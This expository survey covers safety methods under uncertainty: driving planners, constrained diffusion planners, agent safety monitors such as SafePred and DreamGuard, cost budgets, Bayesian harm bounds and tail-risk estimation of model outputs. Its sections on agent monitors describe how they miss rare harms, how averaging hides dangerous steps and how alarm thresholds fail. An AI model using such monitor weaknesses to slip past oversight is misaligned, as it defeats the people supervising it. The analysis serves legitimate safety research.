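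*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2024) builds such trees from MTR's forecasts. To keep planning fast, it groups forecasts that call for the same response, such as braking. From each group it picks the forecast with the highest combined collision risk and probability, so an unlikely but dangerous movement can still get a branch. The tree branches when the predicted positions should be far enough apart to distinguish.

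Bouzidi and colleagues compared several planners on 100 simulated highway merges. The table shows how many merges succeeded, how many the car abandoned and how many ended in a collision.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest forecast | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| One plan for the five likeliest forecasts | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Tree with the two likeliest forecasts | 89 | 8 | 3 |
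| Tree with the four likeliest forecasts | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Tree with two selected forecasts and adaptive branching time | 94 | 5 | 1 |

These collision rates are the most direct comparison of planning with one forecast and with several. Planning for five forecasts at once prevented every collision, but the car gave up nearly three times as often as when it planned for one. The full tree method avoided most of that extra caution. The difference between six collisions and one could be luck, since two equally safe planners would split seven collisions at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

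The baseline also used the most likely forecast rather than an average, so it ignored the other modes. Planning for an average has a different problem, because it may prepare the car for a movement that nobody would make. The experiment therefore supports using several modes, but it doesn't measure the error in the pedestrian example.

### Margins around a single forecast

A planner can also keep a single forecast and surround it with a safety margin. Conformal prediction sets the size of this margin from past errors. The developer takes $n$ situations that the forecaster did not train on, measures the distance between each forecast and the true position, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. The margin is the distance with rank

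$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

If the new situation is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, the forecast error there falls within the margin with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A 95 percent margin needs at least 19 past situations. To cover a whole plan, the developer can compute the margin from the largest error along each forecast path instead of the error at one moment.

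The guarantee holds for any forecaster, including one that averages modes. In the pedestrian example, the average is always wrong by 2 m, so the car has to stay at least 3.5 m from the middle. A margin this large keeps the car safe but makes it too cautious, because it also blocks the harmless path through the middle. If the forecaster predicts two modes instead, its error can be measured from the nearer one, which shrinks the margin to zero and leaves that path open.

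However, the guarantee holds on average across situations and may fail for a rare behavior. If 97 percent of pedestrians stand still and 3 percent step aside, a 95 percent margin around a forecast of "standing still" can be zero. The check would then miss every pedestrian who moves. The guarantee also weakens when the car drives in a new city or people react to it differently than they did in the calibration data.

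### Diffusion planners with safety constraints

Some robots use diffusion models to plan their own movements. Diffuser, introduced in 2022, generates a complete trajectory. At each denoising step, a safety method can act on either the noisy plan or the model's estimate of the clean plan.

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks the points of the noisy plan itself, not an averaged prediction. It uses a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive outside obstacles and negative inside them. After each denoising step, a solver finds the smallest change to the step that satisfies the barrier condition at every point of the plan. The condition forces points inside an obstacle to move out and prevents other points from entering. Under the assumptions of the paper's theorem, the whole plan is safe from some step onward.

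The early points are mostly noise, though, and a point that starts on the wrong side of an obstacle may get stuck there. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap and propose two variants that relax the constraint during the early steps. Later planners build on the same approach. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that refines the plan at every denoising step, and *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) extends the method to several robots.

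Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) use the clean estimate in *DiRecT* and state explicitly that this is a plug-in approximation. At each step, a solver looks for a low-cost plan that satisfies the constraints and stays close to the clean estimate. The method then shifts the noisy plan by the correction times $\alpha_t$, which is small in the early steps. The last step returns the solver's plan directly, so if the solver succeeds at that step, the final plan satisfies the constraints no matter how inaccurate the earlier averages were.

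The next table shows the share of 100 trials in which the robot avoided every obstacle, including some that were not in the training data.

| Method | What it constrains | Broad maze | Narrow maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gradient guidance | Clean estimate, softly | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| SafeDiffuser | Noisy plan | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| Projected Diffusion | Noisy plan | 22% | 78% | 77% |
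| DiRecT | Clean estimate, then the final plan | 97% | 94% | 100% |

The gradient guidance in this test is a form of diffusion posterior sampling and, like DiRecT, uses clean estimates, so averaging alone can't explain the difference between 4 and 97 percent in the broad maze. DiRecT's strict constraint on the final plan is a more likely explanation. Even so, 3 percent of its runs there ended in a collision, possibly because the simulated robot did not follow the plan exactly.

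That final step is hard to copy in image guards, because "safe picture" has no simple geometric definition that a solver could enforce. Kim and colleagues instead use barrier functions to argue for guiding image generation early. Their theorem gives a stronger guarantee when a fixed amount of guidance is applied earlier. It assumes that the unguided sampler does little to push a state across the boundary between safe and unsafe, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

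### Clean estimates compared with sampled plans

*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of averaged against sampled plans. At each denoising step, the method completes many plans from the current noisy one and scores each. It then steers toward a weighted average of them, giving no weight to plans that violate a hard constraint. This average resembles the Safe Denoiser's average over safe images, but the method computes it from sampled completions.

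Jung and colleagues varied how many extra steps they denoised each candidate before estimating the clean output in a single step and scoring that estimate. The task was to move a robot arm past obstacles in four layouts, and success meant reaching the goal safely. With no extra steps, the success rate was 0 to 13 percent, depending on the layout. One step raised it to between 32 and 47 percent, and ten steps to between 70 and 84 percent. The average number of constraint violations also fell, for example from 5.8 with one step to 0.4 with ten in the layout with obstacles on both sides.

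The paper doesn't make clear whether the zero-step or the one-step result represents the plain clean estimate, but the success rate was below 50 percent in both cases. Part of the improvement may also come from variety among the candidate plans. A clean estimate taken directly from one noisy plan is the same for every candidate, so weighting the candidates can't change the result. A few random denoising steps make the candidates different from each other as well as sharper.

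Better candidates take more compute. A 25-step planner that completes a candidate at every step needs 325 network evaluations per candidate path instead of 25, and the real robot used 128 candidates. The method also doesn't guarantee a safe plan, so it includes a separate safety filter as a backup.

### A safe plan for the wrong future

Even a finished driving plan can be unsafe if the forecasts of other vehicles' movements are wrong. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate the car's plan and the movements of nearby vehicles together. At every denoising step, it converts the clean estimate into a path that a car could physically drive, changes the speed where necessary to avoid a collision, then adds noise again and continues.

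In simulated driving scenarios where the original planner always crashed, PC-Diffuser collided 10.3 percent of the time, while three versions of SafeDiffuser collided 79 to 89 percent of the time. The PC-Diffuser paper reports 68 scenarios, but the SafeDiffuser percentages fit a total of 70. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the difference in collision rates.

Filtering only the last step gave a collision rate of 16.9 percent, so correcting the earlier averages as well seems to have helped, although the difference is only four or five scenarios. The earlier corrections also slowed planning to about two plans per second, five times slower than the original planner, while a single correction at the end took 1.5 times as long as the original. Because both versions filtered the finished plan, the experiment can show whether early averages are useful for steering, but not how well they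 would work as the only safety check.

Early in denoising, the forecasts for nearby vehicles are averages too. PC-Diffuser adds a vehicle to its list of dangerous neighbours when the estimated paths come close, and an average could hide that danger until a later step. By the end, the plan contains only one sampled future for each neighbour. If PC-Diffuser planned for the pedestrian this way, the final sample might show the pedestrian stepping left, and the filter would then approve a path 2 m to the right of the middle. Ku and Lyu acknowledge that their method has trouble anticipating human reactions, and suggest adding probabilistic constraints or CVaR. A planner could also sample several futures for the people and vehicles around it and test the finished plan against each one.

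## Agent monitors that judge expected outcomes

AI agents edit files, send messages and operate websites on a user's behalf. A monitor can check each action before the agent takes it, but the harm often depends on what happens afterwards, so the monitor needs a forecast. The agent's history and proposed action correspond to the noisy state, and a completion is one way the task could continue. Expected harm is again the average harm score over the completions.

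Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a company server and proposes deleting a folder of old backups. In 3 percent of such cases the folder holds the only copy of some customer records, and in the rest nobody needs it. If losing the records counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.03.

The link to diffusion is mostly an analogy. Squared error pushes a diffusion network toward an average, whereas a language model describes one outcome, usually a likely one, rather than a blend of intact and lost records. Agent monitors can still miss the 3 percent chance that the records are lost. Some forecast only one outcome, and others average penalties over many runs, harm probabilities over different beliefs about the world, or scores over the steps of a run.

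### One forecast for each action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses a language model as a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to. The world model receives the screen contents, the task, the recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. It describes the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists the policies that the outcome would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score, and if the score is too high, the agent has to propose another action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent changes a computer's Python version to get a project running. The change works immediately but breaks other software that needs the old version.

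If the forecast is $\hat{x}$, the error is $E[h(X)] - h(\hat{x})$. For the backup folder, the most likely outcome is harmless and the error is 0.03. The error can be much larger when the risk is spread across many harmful outcomes. If one harmless outcome has a 10 percent probability and ten harmful ones have 9 percent each, the most likely single outcome is harmless even though the total risk is 90 percent.

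Forecasts sampled from the correct distribution would show harm as often as harm occurs. But Chen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a language model favour likely words. If a single word decided whether the forecast was harmful, and the model gave the harmful word a probability of 3 percent, this setting would reduce that probability to about 1 in 100,000.

Unlike an averaged picture, a single text forecast can mention several outcomes. A world model's forecast could include both the folder's disappearance and the possibility that it holds the only copy of something. SafePred encourages this by prompting for policy violations. The calculation above is therefore a worst case, and the published detection rates don't show how often guards mention unlikely but severe outcomes.

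On recorded web tasks, SafePred labelled 90.6 percent of actions correctly and flagged 4.5 percent of the safe ones. The best guards that don't forecast outcomes were about one percentage point less accurate, and one of them flagged only 2.5 percent of safe actions. The evidence that SafePred reduces delayed harm comes from few cases. The published percentages imply 44 desktop tasks with long-term risks. The unguarded agent completed or abandoned 41 of them without a violation, and the agent with SafePred did so on all 44. The 35 percent success rate that the paper gives for these tasks is the rate for all 100 desktop tasks. The other figures imply that the agent succeeded on 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it.

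SafePred did much worse when Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it against their own guard, DreamGuard. The table shows the share of unsafe runs each guard caught and the share of safe runs it flagged.

| Test set | SafePred: caught | SafePred: false alarms | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (gradual risks) | 37% | 44% | 96% | 4% |
| AgentDojo (attacks through tools) | 34% | 5% | 77% | 29% |
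| ASB (direct and indirect attacks) | 38% | 1% | 74% | 14% |
| ASSE-Security (leaks and misuse) | 15% | 31% | 77% | 10% |

DreamGuard had an advantage in the SafetyDrift comparison because it trained on other runs from that set. Judging by the percentages, the test also probably contained only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs. DreamGuard's better results on the other three sets are more impressive, although it raised many more false alarms on AgentDojo.

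DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network to keep a numerical summary of the run and predict how the proposed action would change it, without writing a forecast. Two other networks score the predicted summary, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. These two networks are trained on labels that come from what happened in recorded runs, so DreamGuard is closer to the image detectors trained on final verdicts than to a guard that judges one written outcome. A call takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred.

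The training target for the gradual danger score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step just before it, then shrinks exponentially with distance. Two states that are both certain to end in harm can therefore have different targets because one is further from the hazardous step, so the score isn't a probability of harm.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) monitors phone agents by predicting the next screen in words and then judging that prediction. On 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded runs, its model caught 79 percent of the unsafe ones. Its precision of 66 percent implies that it also flagged about 40 percent of the safe ones. In live tests with the Qwen3-VL agent, the published scores imply that SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks the agent carried out from 43 to 13 percent. The share of low-risk tasks the agent completed fell from 42 to 34 percent.

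### Estimating the risk over many outcomes

A monitor can also estimate a probability over all the ways a run could continue. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. An expert first chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the system estimates the probabilities by counting transitions between states in recorded runs. In one example with the robot in the kitchen, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 17 percent. The monitor then calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if it is too low.

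In household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept task completion at 80 percent of its original level. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again.

ProbGuard has no Jensen gap within its chain, but it averages over every real situation that gives the same answers to the expert's questions. If none of the questions is about whether a second copy of the backups exists, the dangerous folder and the harmless ones fall into the same state, and the monitor would give all of them a 3 percent risk.

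*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor to judge text while a model is still generating it. The method samples several continuations of a partial answer, scores each completed answer with an existing safety classifier, and uses the average score as the training target. This estimates expected harm directly. The paper notes that an opening that usually leads to harmless text gets a low target even if the actual answer was unsafe. The average also depends on which models wrote the continuations, so the method can use a mixture of models.

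### Several forecasts against one

The closest direct test of one forecast against several used simulated robots, not language-model agents. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that predicts an embedding of the next camera image. The model is trained with squared error, so it predicts an average, as a diffusion network does.

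In the main example, the direct route to a goal takes 10 time steps but crosses ice. The ice breaks half the time, leaving the robot stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ steps, so a 20-step detour is better. The averaged forecast lies between crossing and falling through, so a planner that scores this forecast by its distance from the goal may choose the ice.

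The researchers added a network that samples several possible futures for each plan. They also replaced the distance score with an estimate of the time needed to reach the goal, which is very long once the robot is stuck. On four tasks with irreversible hazards, this planner succeeded 70.1 percent of the time with one averaged future and 91.4 percent with eight sampled ones. Using more than eight didn't help. A planner with one averaged future remained 12 to 26 percentage points behind even when it searched at least 20 times as many plans, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

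The choice of score mattered as much as the sampling. With the original distance score, sampling eight futures raised success only from 61.2 to 63.4 percent, because that score still rates a robot that has fallen through the ice near the goal as close to success. An agent guard could fail in a similar way if it sampled a future with lost records but its judge scored only the gain in free disk space.

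These hazards typically occurred about half the time, often enough for eight samples to catch them. As with images, eight samples would usually miss a 3 percent risk. No comparable experiment seems to exist for language-model agents. Such an experiment would score one forecast and then several for the same proposed action, and compare both results with what happens when the agent repeats the task many times.

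### How much a better forecast would help

A perfect forecast wouldn't remove all the failures. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as a guard that both summarises a likely future and judges whether the run is safe. On LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, the agent failed the safety test 84.2 percent of the time without the guard and 7.5 percent with it. When the guard worked without the written forecast, the rate was 16.3 percent, so the forecast helped. Giving the guard a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only from 7.5 to 5.3 percent. On the other two test sets with this comparison, the true future also removed about a quarter of the remaining failures. The rest must have other causes, such as the guard misreading a correct forecast.

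In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing what a guard tells the agent. They tested a Qwen agent on office-style tasks and scored both its safety and task completion out of 100.

| Guard's feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
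| Result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant explanation, original verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast and verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment shows its immediate result without any forecasting error, yet safety didn't improve. Violations can still happen at later steps, which a test of one action doesn't cover. The reversed guard, which blocked the actions forecast to be safe and allowed the others, had the best safety score, probably because the agent got very little done. A high safety score therefore doesn't prove that a guard's forecasts are good.

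The same study found that letting normal forecasts block actions improved safety for all four agents on office tasks. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for three. The guard used about six times as many tokens (word fragments) on the office tasks as the agent alone. In separate forecasting tests, several models missed more risks at later steps, even where their overall accuracy stayed stable. When risks are rare, accuracy can remain high despite such misses.

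### Limits on average cost

Developers can also build safety into the model's training by limiting an average. Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score its harm, called the cost. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the expected cost within a budget:

$$E[C(x, y)] \le d$$

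The average is taken over prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The cost model scores finished answers, so there is no Jensen gap. But the average can meet the budget while individual answers are far over it. In Safe RLHF, a harmless answer has a negative cost, so harmless answers can offset a harmful one. For example, ninety-nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 average −0.49, which meets a budget of zero. A model could also meet an average limit of 1 percent harmful answers while always giving harmful answers to one prompt in a hundred.

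Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the budget to every answer. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability one". Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and steers it while it writes. It adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and updates it after each token:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

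Here $c_t$ is the nonnegative cost of the new token in its context, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary subtraction. If the budget is 1 and four tokens cost 0.3 each, the remainder falls to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, so the fourth token exceeds the budget. Because costs are never negative, later harmless text can't restore the budget.

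The method then assigns the task an infinite cost once the budget runs out. Even a tiny probability of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite, so any way of choosing tokens that has a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability one.

The limits on each answer are stricter than the original limit on the average, although Ji and colleagues describe them as equivalent. For example, if half the answers have a cost score of 0 and half have a score of 2, the average meets a limit of 1, but half the answers exceed it.

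In practice, the method replaces infinity with a large number. It generates several candidate continuations, and a small network trained on the language model's internal state can estimate how they will turn out. Ji and colleagues report that 91.04 percent of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF. By the theorem, a policy with finite expected cost is safe, but a limited search with an imperfect network may not find one, so Alpaca's unsafe answers don't contradict it. The guarantee also covers only harms included in the cost function. The tests used written answers, so they don't show how well a running budget would work for agents that use tools.

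### Averages over theories of the world

The 3 percent risk that deleting the backup folder causes harm can mean two things. Perhaps 3 percent of such folders hold unique records and the agent cannot tell which. Or perhaps such deletions are either all harmless or all harmful, depending on whether the company's backup system stores duplicates, and the agent is 97 percent sure that it does.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) deal with uncertainty about which theory is true in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their proposed guard keeps a set of theories $\tau$ and updates the probability of each as it sees data $D$. For an action in a given context $x$, the averaged harm probability is

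$$P(H = 1 \mid x, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

where $H = 1$ means harm. This gives 0.03 for the folder. The calculation is correct if the beliefs are, but it hides the fact that one of the two theories predicts certain harm. The authors compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging lets the others outvote that member, whereas acting on the highest estimate would keep the committee safe whoever is right. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, they propose using the harm probability under the theory that maximises

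$$P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

For the folder, the two products are $0.97 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.03 \times 1 = 0.03$. The guard therefore uses the pessimistic theory, which gives a harm probability of 1, and blocks the deletion.

The proof that this bound is safe relies on the true theory eventually becoming the most probable one, given enough independent observations. If another theory then has a larger product of probability and predicted harm, it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory, because its probability is no higher. The proof requires the true theory to be in the set from the start with a probability above zero, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough for a particular agent.

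Before that point, the bound can fall when an action becomes riskier. Suppose the optimistic theory gives the deletion a 5 percent risk for some other reason. Its product is now 0.0485, which is larger than 0.03, so the guard switches to the optimistic theory and the bound drops from 1 to 0.05. A guard with a 10 percent threshold would now allow the deletion, even though it is no safer under the pessimistic theory, and if that theory is true, the bound is too low.

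The cautious guard also blocks many safe actions. If an agent faces 100 unrelated decisions like the original one and its beliefs are well calibrated, the guard blocks all 100, although about 97 would have been harmless. A guard that allows averaged risks up to 5 percent would permit all 100, and about three would cause harm. However, the agent can reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, unlike uncertainty from pure chance. Before deleting anything, it could look for second copies of a few files, which could make one of the theories much less likely.

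### Averages over steps

A monitor that scores every step of a run has to combine the scores. If 49 steps score 0.02 and one scores 0.99, the mean is 0.04. The table compares four ways of combining 50 scores. The last column treats the scores as probabilities of separate, independent harms and calculates the chance that at least one occurs, $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$.

| Run of 50 steps | Mean | Maximum | Highest 10-step mean | Chance of at least one harm |
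|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| One step at 0.99, the rest at 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.996 |
| Ten steps in a row at 0.40, the rest at 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.997 |

The mean nearly hides the single dangerous step. The maximum shows it but doesn't reflect how long a moderate risk lasts. The probability formula reflects both, but it is accurate only if the scores are well calibrated. If the 0.02 is just the score the monitor gives every harmless step, the formula assigns a 64 percent risk to an ordinary run.

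Similar choices arise for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at each token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines mean, maximum, rolling-mean and attention versions. The mean version is linear, so it has no Jensen gap, but a few dangerous tokens among thousands of harmless ones can still have almost no effect on its score.

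An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but even a token that scores far above the rest can receive little weight in a long input. In the usual softmax formula, a token whose attention score is 5 points above all the others receives 75 percent of the weight among 50 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a different failure, in which attention probes trigger too often on long inputs. Its MultiMax design uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. Another version applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

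Taking the maximum score across steps causes false alarms because each extra step is another chance to cross the threshold. If a harmless step crosses it 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, 39 percent of harmless 50-step runs trigger an alarm. Keeping that figure at 5 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per step.

Lin and colleagues choose DreamGuard's threshold from the highest scores in each of a set of safe runs, using the same ranking method as the conformal margins in driving. This controls the false alarm rate per run, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. DreamGuard flagged 4 percent of safe runs on SafetyDrift, the source of the calibration runs, and 29 percent on AgentDojo with the same threshold.

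DreamGuard's score combines immediate danger with two averages of recent scores, one that gives older scores less weight and one over a fixed window. On ASSE-Security, removing these averages lowered the share of unsafe runs it caught from 77 to 70 percent and raised false alarms from 10 to 11 percent. Averaging over recent steps can therefore help when risk builds gradually, provided a separate score can still trigger an alarm for a single step.

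### Small risks over many runs

If each run has a 1 percent chance of harm and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If 1 percent of runs are harmful, a monitor that stops 90 percent of those lowers the risk per run to 0.1 percent. The risk that at least one harmful run gets through is then about 10 percent over 100 runs and 63 percent over 1,000 runs, which is about the same as the risk over 100 runs without the monitor.

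A language model's likeliest answer can be a poor guide to the range of answers it might give, much as one likely forecast can be a poor guide to the possible outcomes of an agent's action. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests with no special wording to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0 percent of the requests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found the same problem with small samples from a Gemma model. The model's estimated failure rate started near zero and settled at roughly 5 to 8 percent, depending on the temperature, only after a moderate number of repeats.

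Testing every request thousands of times would take a lot of computation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates how likely each test request is to produce a given behaviour and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. The growth is regular enough to forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as were tested.

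The 63 percent figure assumes that each run carries an independent 1 percent risk of harm. If the 1 percent is instead the chance that the agent has a mistaken belief that makes every run harmful, there is a 99 percent chance that no run does harm and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. The average is one harmful run per 100 in both cases.
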